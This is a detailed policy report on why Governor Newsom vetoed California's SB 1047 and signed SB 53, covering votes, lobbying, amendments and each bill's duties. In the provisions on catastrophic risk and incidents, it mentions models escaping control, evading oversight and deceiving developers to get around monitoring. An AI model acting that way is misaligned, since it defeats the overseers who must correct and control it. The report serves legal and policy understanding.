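# Why California vetoed SB 1047 and enacted SB 53, and what that shows about what blocks frontier AI rules

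## The two bills, the people involved and the question they raise

SB 1047 and SB 53 are California bills on the safety of the most capable artificial intelligence models. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote both, and the legislature passed both by wide margins. Governor Gavin Newsom, also a Democrat, vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. Exactly a year later he signed SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026.

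SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, would have required developers to take precautions against catastrophe and held them accountable if they didn't. SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, mostly requires them to publish the precautions they have chosen and report certain incidents. A California law on frontier AI reaches further than state laws usually do. The Office of Governor Gavin Newsom, in *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), counted 32 of the world's top 50 AI companies in the state. SB 1047 would also have covered companies based elsewhere that did business in California, according to *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* on Kris Yotam's wiki.

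A *frontier model* is a general-purpose AI model among the most capable of its time. Capability is hard to define in a statute, so both bills identify these models mainly by a *compute threshold*, an amount of training computation above which legal duties apply. Both set it at 10^26 operations, where an operation is a single arithmetic step such as multiplying two numbers. Few firms could afford to train a model above this threshold. Wiener's office, in a statement reprinted in the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025), put the training costs of the companies concerned at hundreds of millions of dollars. Each bill also has a financial test. SB 1047 covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, with a separate rule for expensive modifications of them, while SB 53 keeps its heavier duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

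An *open model*, such as Meta's Llama models, is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and modify. *Preemption* occurs when federal law displaces state law. Congress can override existing state laws or forbid states to legislate on a subject at all. Congress had passed no general law on frontier models when either bill reached Newsom, and his office presented SB 53 as filling that gap.

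### How the bills passed

California's legislature has two houses, an Assembly of 80 members and a Senate of 40. A member introduces a bill, committees hear and amend it, and the full house votes. An ordinary bill needs 41 votes in the Assembly and 21 in the Senate, according to the California State Capitol Museum's *Life Cycle of a Bill*. Those are majorities of all the seats, so an absence or abstention has the same effect as a no vote.

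The other house then goes through the same steps. If it amends the bill, the first house must vote again on the changed text. *How California Policies Are Made*, from the California Budget & Policy Center, calls this a "concurrence" vote. Both of Wiener's bills began in the Senate and the Assembly amended both, so the Senate voted on each bill twice. Only the second vote was on the text that went to the governor.

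| Date | Bill | Event | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 February 2024 | SB 1047 | Wiener introduces the bill | |
| 21 May 2024 | SB 1047 | Senate passes an early version | 32–1 |
| 15 August 2024 | SB 1047 | Wiener amends it heavily | |
| 28 August 2024 | SB 1047 | Assembly passes it | 48–16 |
| 29 August 2024 | SB 1047 | Senate passes the amended text | 30–9 |
| 29 September 2024 | SB 1047 | Newsom vetoes it | |
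| 30 November 2024 | SB 1047 | Time for an override runs out | |
| January 2025 | SB 53 | Wiener introduces the bill | |
| 28 May 2025 | SB 53 | Senate passes an early version | 37–0 |
| July 2025 | SB 53 | Wiener expands it | |
| 12 September 2025 | SB 53 | Assembly passes it | 59–7 |
| 13 September 2025 | SB 53 | Senate passes the amended text | 29–8 |
| 29 September 2025 | SB 53 | Newsom signs it | |
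| 1 January 2026 | SB 53 | The law takes effect | |

The Assembly's final vote on SB 53 was 59–7, according to the roll call in the California State Assembly's *Assembly Daily Journal* (2025). All seven members who voted no were Republicans, and four other Republicans voted yes. The Senate's floor analysis, printed at 10:23 on the night of the vote, gives the Assembly count as 45–7 but notes that no roll call was available, so this was probably a running tally. The Senate's final vote was 29–8, according to the California State Senate's *Senate Daily Summary* (2025).

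The early Senate votes are poor evidence of overwhelming support for the bills. When the Senate voted 37–0 for SB 53 in May 2025, the bill did not yet contain its controversial duties on developers, which came with the Assembly's amendments. Wiener softened SB 1047 in August 2024, dropping a proposed state division for frontier models and the penalty of perjury, yet the noes in the Senate rose from one to nine. In the final votes, which are the ones to compare, the two bills were close in the Senate and eleven votes apart in the Assembly.

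### What a veto does

A governor of California can sign or veto a bill. If the governor does neither within 12 or 30 days, depending on the time of year, the bill becomes law without a signature, according to the California Department of General Services' *Bills (AB/SB)*. Newsom therefore had to veto SB 1047 by 30 September 2024 to stop it from becoming law, and he did so a day before the deadline.

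The governor vetoes a bill by returning it to the house where it began, with a message stating any objections. Newsom's 2024 veto message is the main written record of his reasons. In brief, he objected that the bill singled out models by their size and ignored where and how people used them.

According to the state constitution, as published in Justia's *California Constitution*, the legislature can enact a vetoed bill if two-thirds of the full membership of each house votes for it again within 60 days, not counting joint recesses. That takes 54 votes in the Assembly and 27 in the Senate. SB 1047 had received 30 votes in the Senate, three more than an override requires, and 48 in the Assembly, six too few. About fifteen Assembly members had not voted, so an override was at least arithmetically possible.

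The legislature did not override the veto, and hardly anyone who knows Sacramento would have expected it to. According to the lobbyist Chris Micheli's *Data on California Veto Overrides* (2024), it last overrode the veto of a bill in July 1979, and its last override of any kind, on a single item of spending, was in February 1980. In 2012, Republicans forced an override vote on a bill to keep state parks open and lost (Los Angeles Times, *Republicans fail in rare attempt to override governor’s veto*, 2012).

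The Legislature usually has enough votes to override a veto. CalMatters (2024) found that 170 of the 189 bills Newsom vetoed in 2024 had passed both houses by more than two-thirds. SB 1047 had not, but the bills that had were not overridden either. Dan Schnur, who teaches politics at several California universities, told CalMatters that a governor who has lost an override tends to veto more bills, especially those of members who voted against him. Wiener put the lack of overrides down to habit, saying "veto overrides just don't happen" after Newsom vetoed another of his bills.

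Thad Kousser, a political scientist at the University of California, San Diego, told CalMatters that legislators are sometimes glad to have the governor kill a bill so that they don't have to vote against it. If he is right, a wide margin in the legislature overstates how many members wanted the law. It is unclear how far this applies to SB 1047, because the roll call doesn't distinguish members who voted yes while hoping for a veto from those who wanted the bill to become law.

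Newsom vetoed 15.7 percent of the bills that reached him that year, close to the recent average of about 15 percent, so the veto was not unusual in itself.

### Supporters and opponents

In California, a bill's "sponsors" are outside organizations that promote it, and its author is the legislator who carries it. SB 1047 had three sponsors: the Center for AI Safety, which focuses on society-wide risks from AI; Economic Security California, which advocates on economic policy; and Encode, a youth-founded group that campaigns for AI safeguards. Encode and Economic Security California's political arm also sponsored SB 53. The Secure AI Project, which works on AI safety policy, replaced the Center for AI Safety as the third sponsor.

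SB 1047 was also supported by Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern AI research, and by Elon Musk, who runs an AI company. At least 113 current and former employees of the leading AI companies signed a letter asking Newsom to approve the bill.

The opposition to SB 1047 in 2024 was broad, and its members wanted different things. Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill or raised concerns about it. Google and Microsoft asked for substantial changes. Anthropic also asked for changes, got a number of them, and then told Newsom that the new version's benefits probably outweighed its costs. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and the start-up incubator Y Combinator fought the bill. The best-known opponents among researchers were Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, and Yann LeCun, then at Meta. Nine California Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi, publicly opposed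 the bill even though it came from a state senator of their own party.

After the veto, Newsom convened a Working Group of experts to advise on frontier models. Li led it with Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court, and Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at the University of California, Berkeley. The group published its final report in June 2025, and Wiener drew on it for SB 53. When Newsom signed the bill, the three leaders said in a joint statement that it moved the state towards the principles they had set out.

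The trade associations, by contrast, did not change their position. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association opposed SB 1047 in 2024, and all three were still listed as opponents of SB 53 days before its final votes. The Chamber had thanked Newsom for vetoing SB 1047, which it said would have stifled innovation. He signed SB 53 a year later despite the Chamber's opposition.

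### What it means for an objection to matter

The legislature passed both bills, so the obstacle in 2024 was the governor. Why did he veto SB 1047 and sign SB 53?

Some people explain the veto by the objections of SB 1047's critics, who said that the evidence of danger was thin, that the bill aimed at the wrong target, that it would burden start-ups and harm open models, that the federal government should act instead, and that China would gain. Others explain it by company lobbying and Newsom's own interests. Several of these explanations could be true together, and people who disagree about them are often answering different questions, because an objection can matter in more than one way.

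One kind of influence is the *stated reason*, which someone gives in a letter, a speech or a veto message. It is the easiest kind to document and the weakest evidence of what motivated anyone. Micheli sorted the 2024 vetoes by the explanation in each message and attributed 30 percent to budget concerns, 27 percent to policy disagreements and 22 percent to bills that were unnecessary or encroached on another agency's work. These figures count only the reasons a governor chose to write down. Newsom gave routine reasons for vetoing another AI bill, SB 892, nine days before he vetoed SB 1047. He wrote that the bill, which covered the state's purchases of automated decision systems, would disrupt work already under way and cost money outside the budget (California State Senate, *Senate File Governor's Vetoes*, 2024). Asked about the gap between Newsom and the legislature, his spokesperson Izzy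 Gardon gave the standard answer for a governor's office, that Newsom decides on each bill's merits.

An objection can also *change the text*. The evidence for this is better because anyone can compare two drafts. Opponents of SB 1047 attacked the penalty of perjury, and Wiener removed it. The cause of a change is not always clear, though. The Chamber of Progress, another trade association, complained that SB 53 identified developers by whether they had spent $100 million on computation. The enacted law uses a revenue test instead, which fits the complaint but does not prove that the complaint caused the change. An objection that changes a bill's text also does not necessarily decide whether the bill becomes law. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 even though many of its critics' demands had been met before it reached him.

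Finally, an objection can *decide the outcome*, meaning that without it the governor would have acted differently. Nobody can observe this directly, because a decisive objection may never be written down, and the veto message may discuss at length one that made no difference. An objection may also decide the outcome indirectly, if it caused SB 53 to be narrowed and Newsom signed only because the bill was narrow. The best available check is to test each explanation against both decisions. The trade associations, for instance, were opposed in both years, so their opposition alone cannot explain why Newsom vetoed one bill and signed the other.

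## What SB 1047 would have required

Newsom vetoed the enrolled version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), which is the final wording that both houses passed. It would mainly have required the developer of a very expensive model to take reasonable care to keep the model from causing a catastrophe, and not to release it while an unreasonable risk remained. Most of the other provisions would have made developers write down how they would do this or let outsiders check that they had.

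### Which models and which harms

Until 2027, a new model would have been a "covered model" only if it exceeded both the 10^26 compute threshold and the $100 million cost threshold. The developer would have estimated the cost using average market prices for cloud computing at the start of training, so a company with its own chips would have counted the price of renting them.

SB 1047's two tests for a training run, more than 10^26 operations and a cost of more than $100 million, coincide when 10^18 operations cost one dollar. If computing were cheaper than that, a run of 10^26 operations would cost less than $100 million and the bill would not have covered it. Cheaper computing therefore could not have brought small firms under the bill.

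The bill set a lower threshold for fine-tuning, which means adjusting an existing model's weights by training it on more data. Anyone who spent more than $10 million fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations would have created a new covered model and taken on a developer's duties. At a dollar per 10^18 operations, that much fine-tuning costs $30 million, so in practice the minimum cost could have been well above $10 million. From 2027, the state's Government Operations Agency would have reset both operation thresholds every year, but it could not have changed the dollar amounts, which would have risen only with inflation.

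The bill was meant to prevent what it called "critical harms." These included the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon that causes mass casualties. They also included cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that cause mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage, if a model carries out the attack or gives precise instructions for it. Harm on the same scale also counted if a model caused it while acting with little human oversight, and if the model's conduct would be a crime of intent, recklessness or gross negligence had a person done it. The bill also covered other grave harms of comparable severity. It did not define "mass casualties."

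A harm did not count if the model only supplied information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. It also did not count if someone combined the model with other software and the model did not materially contribute to the danger.

### What a developer had to do

Before training began, the developer had to secure the model against theft and misuse, including by well-resourced attackers. It also had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown," which meant stopping the training run, the model and every copy under the developer's control, modified or not. This did not cover copies that other people had downloaded, a limit the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection stressed in *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) to reassure users of open models.

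The bill would also have required the developer to write a safety framework, called a "safety and security protocol," explaining how it would assess and limit catastrophic risk. The protocol had to describe how the developer would test for critical harm, including harm that might become possible after someone modified the model, and when the developer would shut the model down. The wording had to be clear enough for an outsider to tell whether the developer was following the protocol. The developer had to put senior staff in charge of compliance and publish the protocol, withholding only what it needed to for public safety, trade secrets or legal confidentiality. The attorney general could demand the full version.

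The bill would have held developers to a standard of "reasonable care" without listing the tests they should run or the results that were good enough. In *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, Nathan Calvin explained the standard as the care a reasonable person would have taken in that situation. Calvin worked for the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, one of the bill's sponsors. To decide whether a developer had met the standard, a court would consider the quality of its protocol, whether it had followed the protocol, how rigorously it had investigated the risks, and how all this compared with what developers of similarly powerful models did. No single factor was conclusive, so a company could follow its own protocol fully and still lose in court if the protocol was much weaker than its competitors'.

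The bill would have imposed more duties before a developer released a model or used it for anything besides training and evaluation. These duties would have covered use inside the company, such as having an unreleased model write its software. The developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause critical harm, record its tests in enough detail for others to repeat them, and put safeguards in place. It would also have had to ensure, as far as reasonably possible, that people could trace the model's actions back to it.

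From 1 January 2026, the developer would have had to hire an outside auditor every year to check its compliance with every duty described so far. It would also have had to publish the auditor's report, with the same limited redactions. The state's binding rules for auditors were not due until 1 January 2027, so the first audits could have taken place without them.

An executive at least as senior as the chief technology officer would have had to sign a statement of compliance each year, starting within 30 days of the model's first release or other use. The statement would have had to assess the risk that even full compliance with the protocol would not prevent a critical harm.

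Developers would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident to the attorney general. An incident was an event that demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm, even if nobody was hurt. Examples included the theft or escape of a model's weights, a critical failure of the controls on a model, and a model acting on its own without a user's request.

### Computing providers and whistleblowers

SB 1047 would have placed some duties on companies that rent out clusters of machines with a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second, enough to perform 10^26 operations in about eleven and a half days at full speed. When a customer used enough computing power to train a covered model, the operator would have had to record who the customer was and how it paid, and assess whether it intended to train such a model. The operator would also have had to keep the records for seven years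 and be able to shut down the customer's training or use of models. Such rules are called "know your customer" rules, a term from banking.

The bill would also have barred developers from preventing employees from taking safety concerns to the attorney general or the state's Labor Commissioner, or punishing them for doing so. Employees would have needed reasonable cause to believe that the developer was breaking the bill's safety rules or that a model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The second ground would have applied even if the model was too small for the bill to cover and the employer had broken no law. The bill counted contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on these risks as employees. Each developer would also have had to run an anonymous internal channel for complaints and send monthly updates to the person who complained.

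### Enforcement

The attorney general could have sued for a civil penalty only if, on or after 1 January 2026, a violation caused death, bodily harm, property damage or theft, or created an imminent threat to public safety. The maximum penalty would have been 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones. Computing providers would have faced much smaller penalties, starting at $50,000 and capped at $10 million for a set of related violations.

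A developer could owe more than those percentages because the attorney general could also seek damages, including punitive damages. A critical harm could easily cost more than the model itself. Developers could not use contracts to shift this liability to their customers.

The attorney general could also ask a court for an injunction, an order to do something or stop doing it, and the bill did not limit this power to cases of harm. Calvin argued that such a limit applied anyway, because California courts grant injunctions only against wrongful acts that threaten irreparable injury.

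### The Board of Frontier Models and CalCompute

The Government Operations Agency would have issued the yearly thresholds, the rules for auditors and non-binding guidance on preventing critical harm. A new nine-member Board of Frontier Models would have had to approve all of these before they took effect. The governor would have appointed five members, subject to Senate confirmation: one from the open-source community, one from the AI industry, and one expert each in weapons of mass destruction, AI safety and the cybersecurity of infrastructure. The speaker of the Assembly would have appointed two academics, and the Senate Rules Committee would have appointed the other two members. No member could have a financial interest in a company the board regulated, which would have made the industry seat harder to fill.

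The bill would also have required a 14-member consortium to draw up a plan by 1 January 2026 for CalCompute, a publicly owned computing cluster for researchers and start-ups that could not afford their own. The University of California was the preferred host. Even the planning depended on the legislature funding it in a budget.

### How the text changed during 2024

Wiener's first version, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), was harsher in most respects and worked differently. Before training a model, a developer would have had to decide whether it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model would have a hazardous capability or come close to one. A developer that could exclude this would have certified so under penalty of perjury and been exempt from most of the other duties. Otherwise, the developer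 would have had to follow all applicable guidance, including that of a new state body, the Frontier Model Division, and write a protocol giving "reasonable assurance" of safety.

That version set no minimum training cost. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and any model of similar ability, which would have brought in more developers as training became more efficient. Courts could order a developer to delete a model's weights and could impose a penalty of 10 or 30 percent of the model's development costs, excluding labor, for any violation, even one that hurt no one.

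Critics of the perjury clause said that developers could go to jail for getting a safety assessment wrong. According to Brookings, a research institute in Washington, Y Combinator promoted this claim. It was wrong, because perjury requires a knowingly false statement. Still, the clause did add the threat of criminal charges to a judgment that nobody yet knew how to make reliably.

By June the bill had its $100 million floor, and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection was making other parts of it stricter. The committee removed the exemption for developers who could certify that their models were safe, and required outside audits from 2028. It kept penalties for violations that had caused no harm, though Wiener promised to keep working on enforcement.

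Anthropic, one of the companies the bill would have regulated, proposed the most detailed changes. On 23 July Anthropic (2024) wrote to Buffy Wicks, who chaired the Assembly's appropriations committee, that it did not support the bill but would if the legislature adopted all the amendments it proposed. Its main objection was to what it called pre-harm enforcement, in which the state sets standards and sues companies that miss them before any harm has occurred. The company argued that nobody yet knew which precautions worked. It had spent months on its own safety framework and still found many ambiguities when it first applied the framework to a product launch.

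Anthropic wanted to rely on deterrence. Companies would write and publish their own protocols, and before a catastrophe the state would mainly check that they had one, followed it and told the truth about it. If a weak protocol contributed to a catastrophe, the developer would share the liability, even if someone else had misused the model. Anthropic argued that a laptop maker is not liable when a terrorist uses its laptop to plan an attack, because it could not have prevented the misuse, but that a developer can train a model to refuse.

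Wiener amended the bill on 15 August. The table compares Anthropic's main requests with the enrolled text.

| Anthropic's request in July | The enrolled text |
|---|---|
| Before any harm, act only against missing, ignored or misrepresented protocols and imminent catastrophic risks | Partly granted: civil penalties need harm or imminent danger, but injunctions do not |
| Make the quality of the protocol a factor in judging reasonable care | Granted |
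| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | Granted, but some of its powers went to the Government Operations Agency |
| Remove references to perjury | Granted |
| Drop the rule that developers and cloud companies charge uniform prices | Granted |
| Stop naming deletion of a model's weights as a remedy | Granted, though courts could still order any relief they thought appropriate |
| Set the fine-tuning line at $10 million or 10 percent of the original model's cost, whichever is greater | Partly granted: $10 million, plus a minimum number of operations |
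| Drop the know-your-customer rules for computing providers | Refused |
| Allow 15 days to report an incident | Refused: still 72 hours |
| Limit whistleblower protection to employees, and to false statements about the protocol or failure to follow it | Mostly refused, with lighter duties for contractors |
| Remove the catch-all category of critical harm | Refused |

Wiener said the amendments took Anthropic's concerns into account, according to the Los Angeles Times' *This controversial California AI bill was amended to quell Silicon Valley fears* (2024). They also replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care," which Brookings expected to mean less rigor and more legal certainty.

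The final text was stricter in some respects. Annual audits would have begun in 2026, two years earlier than in the June draft. Developers would also have had to publish their protocols and audit reports, which the earlier text required them only to send to the state.

On 21 August Anthropic (2024) wrote to Newsom that the bill was now "halfway between our suggested version and the original bill." It viewed the bill favorably but was not certain of that judgment. Besides the requests Wiener had refused, it worried that auditors would check compliance with all the bill's duties, including the vague duty to take reasonable care, under rules that a state agency had yet to write. Auditing could bring back some of the pre-harm enforcement that the amendments had removed. Anthropic also blamed the bill's supporters for some of the opposition, saying they had been slow to take the bill's unnecessary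 burdens seriously.

Russell Wald of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI told the Los Angeles Times that the amendments were more "about optics than substance" and did little for universities and open-source developers. That is a little unfair, because the $10 million threshold for fine-tuning was a real concession to people who adapt open models. It did less for the companies that release those models, because they still had to take reasonable care over what others might do with them. Meta declined to comment on the amendments. A week earlier, its state policy manager, Kevin McKinley, had called SB 1047 "actually a really hard bill to red line and fix."

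Newsom's objections seem to have played no part in these changes. In *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, a statement from his office, Wiener complained that he would have welcomed the governor's criticisms while he could still amend the bill. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but if he is right, he spent the summer bargaining with companies and legislators without knowing what the governor would accept.

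### A laboratory and a start-up

Suppose a laboratory spent $150 million on computing power for a training run of 1.5 × 10^26 operations. The run would have met both tests for a covered model, so the laboratory would have had to comply with every requirement described above, from the protocol before training to the yearly audits. The maximum civil penalty would have been $15 million for a first violation and $45 million for a later one.

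Suppose the laboratory never publishes a protocol, but nothing goes wrong. Under the February text, it would have had to give its protocol to the Frontier Model Division. Failing to do so could have cost it $15 million or more, because that version based the penalty on all development costs except labor. Under the enrolled text, it would owe no civil penalty, because the violation has neither harmed nor endangered anyone. The attorney general could at most seek an injunction. If the laboratory instead neglected its security and thieves stole the weights, a court could impose the $15 million penalty and award damages for anyone the theft harmed.

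Under the final text of SB 1047, a start-up that spent $2 million fine-tuning an open model would not have counted as a developer, even if the open model was itself a covered model, because the threshold was $10 million. It would not have needed a protocol, an audit, a statement or incident reports, though ordinary law would still have applied. The June draft would probably have exempted the start-up too, because at a dollar per 10^18 operations, $2 million buys only a fifteenth of that draft's fine-tuning threshold. But the June draft measured fine-tuning only in operations and let the Frontier Model Division change the threshold from 2027, so cheaper computing or a new regulation could have brought the start-up under the bill later. The dollar threshold in the final text removed that risk.

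The new line also left an apparent drafting error. The bill classed a lightly fine-tuned copy of a covered model as a derivative only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. Under a literal reading, the start-up's version was neither a covered model nor a derivative, so the original developer's duties concerning derivatives did not extend to it. A court might well have read the clause more broadly, since the bill called for a liberal construction to achieve its purposes. The original developer also had to plan for later modifications of its model, however the clause was read.

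## What SB 53 requires and what was left out

In his veto message, Newsom complained that SB 1047 lacked an "empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems." He asked the Working Group to provide one, and Wiener based SB 53 on the group's report.

### The Working Group's report

Li, Cuéllar and Chayes led the group that wrote *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025). Its members were scholars mainly from Stanford, Berkeley and the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a research institute. The group released a draft in March 2025, collected comments and published the final version on 17 June. They offered eight principles, summed up their approach as "trust but verify," and argued neither for nor against any particular bill.

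Trust here means that companies choose their own safeguards, because they know their models best, and publish their choices. Verification means that the state and the public can check whether the published account is true. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) explained the purpose more fully a year after SB 53 passed. Because AI changes so fast, early rules may entrench the wrong precautions, but waiting may leave people unprotected. A disclosure law gives legislators evidence for writing better rules later. Several people worked on both reports, including Cuéllar, who has since joined Anthropic, so the second is best read as the designers' own account of the approach.

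The case for verification rested largely on history. Tobacco and oil companies misrepresented what they knew about their products' harms while governments were deciding how to regulate them. Bommasani and colleagues did not accuse AI companies of the same motives, but they found the industry secretive. On a 2024 index of public disclosure, 14 major developers averaged 31 percent for openness about how they reduce risks.

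The group recommended several ways to check what companies publish. It wanted protection for whistleblowers, including people who report dangerous conduct that breaks no law, and an incident reporting system that is mandatory for developers and voluntary for users. It also called third-party risk assessment "essential," since developers alone cannot fully understand the risks of their own technology. By this it mostly meant outside researchers testing models. Companies' terms of service often forbid such tests, so the group wanted a "safe harbor," or legal protection, for researchers who do them in the public interest. Based on its historical cases, the group also stressed third-party audits, which check more narrowly whether a company follows its own framework and the law.

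### From January to September 2025

Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 53 in January 2025 as a placeholder that only stated an intent to legislate on frontier models. At the end of February he announced amendments that protected whistleblowers and revived CalCompute, the public computing cluster from SB 1047. He added the duties on developers in July, three weeks after the Working Group's final report. Wiener's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* describes the new text, which would require the largest companies to publish their safety protocols and risk evaluations and report critical safety incidents to the attorney general within 15 days. He called this text "a working draft" and invited comments, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*.

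Wiener copied several of the Working Group's principles into the bill's opening findings almost word for word. One principle listed whistleblower protections, third-party evaluations and public information sharing as key instruments of transparency. The bill's version left out third-party evaluations, and the July text did not require them.

On 16 July, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed yearly audits by independent firms, comparing self-assessment to letting students grade their own exams. Wiener agreed to the proposal. The auditor would have checked whether a developer had substantially complied with its own protocol and whether the protocol was clear enough to judge compliance. The committee accepted that few firms could yet do this work, so it delayed the requirement until 2030. It also argued that a legal duty would help create a market for auditors.

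Wiener amended the bill again in late August and on 5 September, mostly in the companies' favor. The table compares the committee's July text with the enacted law.

| Subject | July text | Enacted law |
|---|---|---|
| Audits | Yearly from 2030 | None |
| Revenue line for the main duties | $100 million | $500 million |
| Changes to the definition of a covered developer | Attorney general, by regulation | Legislature, with advice from the Department of Technology |
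| Theft of model weights | Always reportable | Reportable only if it results in death or bodily injury |
| A model's first crossing of its developer's own danger threshold | Reportable | Not reportable in itself |
| Risk assessments of models in internal use | Published, with redactions | Summaries sent confidentially to the state |
| Ability to shut down a model | Developer must disclose whether it has it | No disclosure required |
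| Contractors who report dangers | Protected | Not protected |
| Maximum civil penalty | $10,000 to $10 million, depending on knowledge and danger | $1 million for any violation |

The enacted law lowered the maximum penalty for the worst violations but raised it for minor ones. The July text's $10 million maximum applied only to a developer that knowingly created a serious danger and had done so before. A developer that unknowingly published a harmless document late would have faced a fine of up to $10,000, and nothing if it was a first violation and the developer fixed it within 30 days. Under the enacted law, the maximum for the same lapse is $1 million, with no grace period, although the amount has to reflect the severity of the violation. The California Chamber of Commerce and two other trade associations objected that this was excessive for what might be a paperwork error.

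It is hard to tell who asked for which cut. The privacy committee wrote in September that the changes were meant "to address opposition concerns." Wiener said at a hearing on 11 September that he had worked on them with stakeholders "including the administration," meaning Newsom's (transcript in CalMatters, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection*, 2025). Adam Billen of Encode, which co-sponsored the bill, also said that the final round of changes came out of negotiations with the governor's administration and stakeholders.

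Wiener's communications director, Erik Mebust, told the San Francisco Public Press that technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics had also taken part. Anthropic gave technical help, and Wiener talked with TechNet. When the newspaper asked who was behind particular edits, a spokesperson for Wiener said the office was "unable to answer these questions." Nobody has publicly taken responsibility for deleting the audit requirement. The privacy committee, which had added it in July, approved the bill without it, 12 to 1.

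Newsom's office helped negotiate SB 53, a large change from 2024, when Wiener seems to have finished SB 1047 without knowing what the governor would accept. A governor is unlikely to veto a text his own staff negotiated, so the September amendments are good evidence of what Newsom was willing to sign. They do not prove that he insisted on each of them, or that he would have vetoed SB 53 if it had still required audits starting years later.

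### Which developers and which risks

As enacted, *Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025) keeps SB 1047's compute threshold of 10^26 operations, which includes the developer's fine-tuning and other later training. A company that trains, or starts to train, a model above that threshold is a "frontier developer." If it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year, it is a "large frontier developer" and has most of the law's duties. The San Francisco Public Press counted five Bay Area companies that SB 53 would regulate: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI.

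SB 53 has no minimum training cost, so smaller companies will cross its compute threshold as computing gets cheaper, though they will have only the lighter duties. SB 1047's $100 million floor would have prevented this. A start-up that spends $2 million fine-tuning an open model is far below the SB 53 threshold. At a dollar per 10^18 operations, it would use 2 percent of the computing that makes a company a frontier developer.

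A laboratory that has raised billions from investors but has little revenue also falls in the lighter tier, however capable its models are. The Working Group had warned against thresholds based on a developer's general characteristics, because small companies such as China's DeepSeek can build powerful models. The trade associations quoted this warning in their letter against SB 53. At the hearing, Wiener defended the revenue threshold as a way to spare start-ups the obligations placed on Google, Meta or OpenAI.

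The law is about "catastrophic risk." This is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion of property damage. The incident must also involve the model in one of these ways:

- It gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
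- It carries out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- It escapes the control of its developer or user.

Risks from information already available elsewhere in similar form do not count, and neither do lawful federal government activities or falls in a company's share price.

### What developers must publish

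A large frontier developer must write, publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must explain how the developer decides whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, how it responds to that risk, and how it reviews those measures before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company. It must also cover cybersecurity, the use of outside assessors, incident response, internal governance and the risk that a model used internally will evade human oversight.

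SB 53 sets no minimum standard for any of these subjects. A developer has to describe its approach to each one, but a weak approach would satisfy the law if the developer described it accurately and followed it. The developer must review the framework at least once a year and can lower its standards at any time, provided it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The main restraint is publicity, since outsiders can compare a company's framework with another company's, or with its own from last year, and ask why it changed.

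When a developer releases a new frontier model or substantially changes an old one, it must also publish a transparency report. A smaller frontier developer need only give the release date, supported languages, intended uses, any restrictions on use and a way to contact the company. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, and state the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. The July text would have required more about those evaluators, including how much access they had before release, whether they were independent and what the developer had forbidden them to disclose. Without these details, it is hard for readers to judge how thorough the outside testing was.

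Developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. They may redact their documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must describe what kind of material they removed and why, and keep the unredacted version for five years. SB 53 does not give any official the right to demand that version, while SB 1047 would have let the attorney general do so.

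### Internal use and critical safety incidents

Some of the most serious risks may appear before a model's release, while a company is using it for its own work. SB 53 therefore requires large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. They must do this every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. The summaries are confidential and exempt from the state's public records law.

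All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the same office within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The trade associations complained that a company might not know all the facts within 15 days, though the law lets companies amend their reports later. Members of the public can also submit reports, but the office does not have to review them.

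Where the Working Group had favored a broad definition of incidents, so that the state could learn of harms nobody had predicted, SB 53 has a closed list of four:

- unauthorized access to a model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

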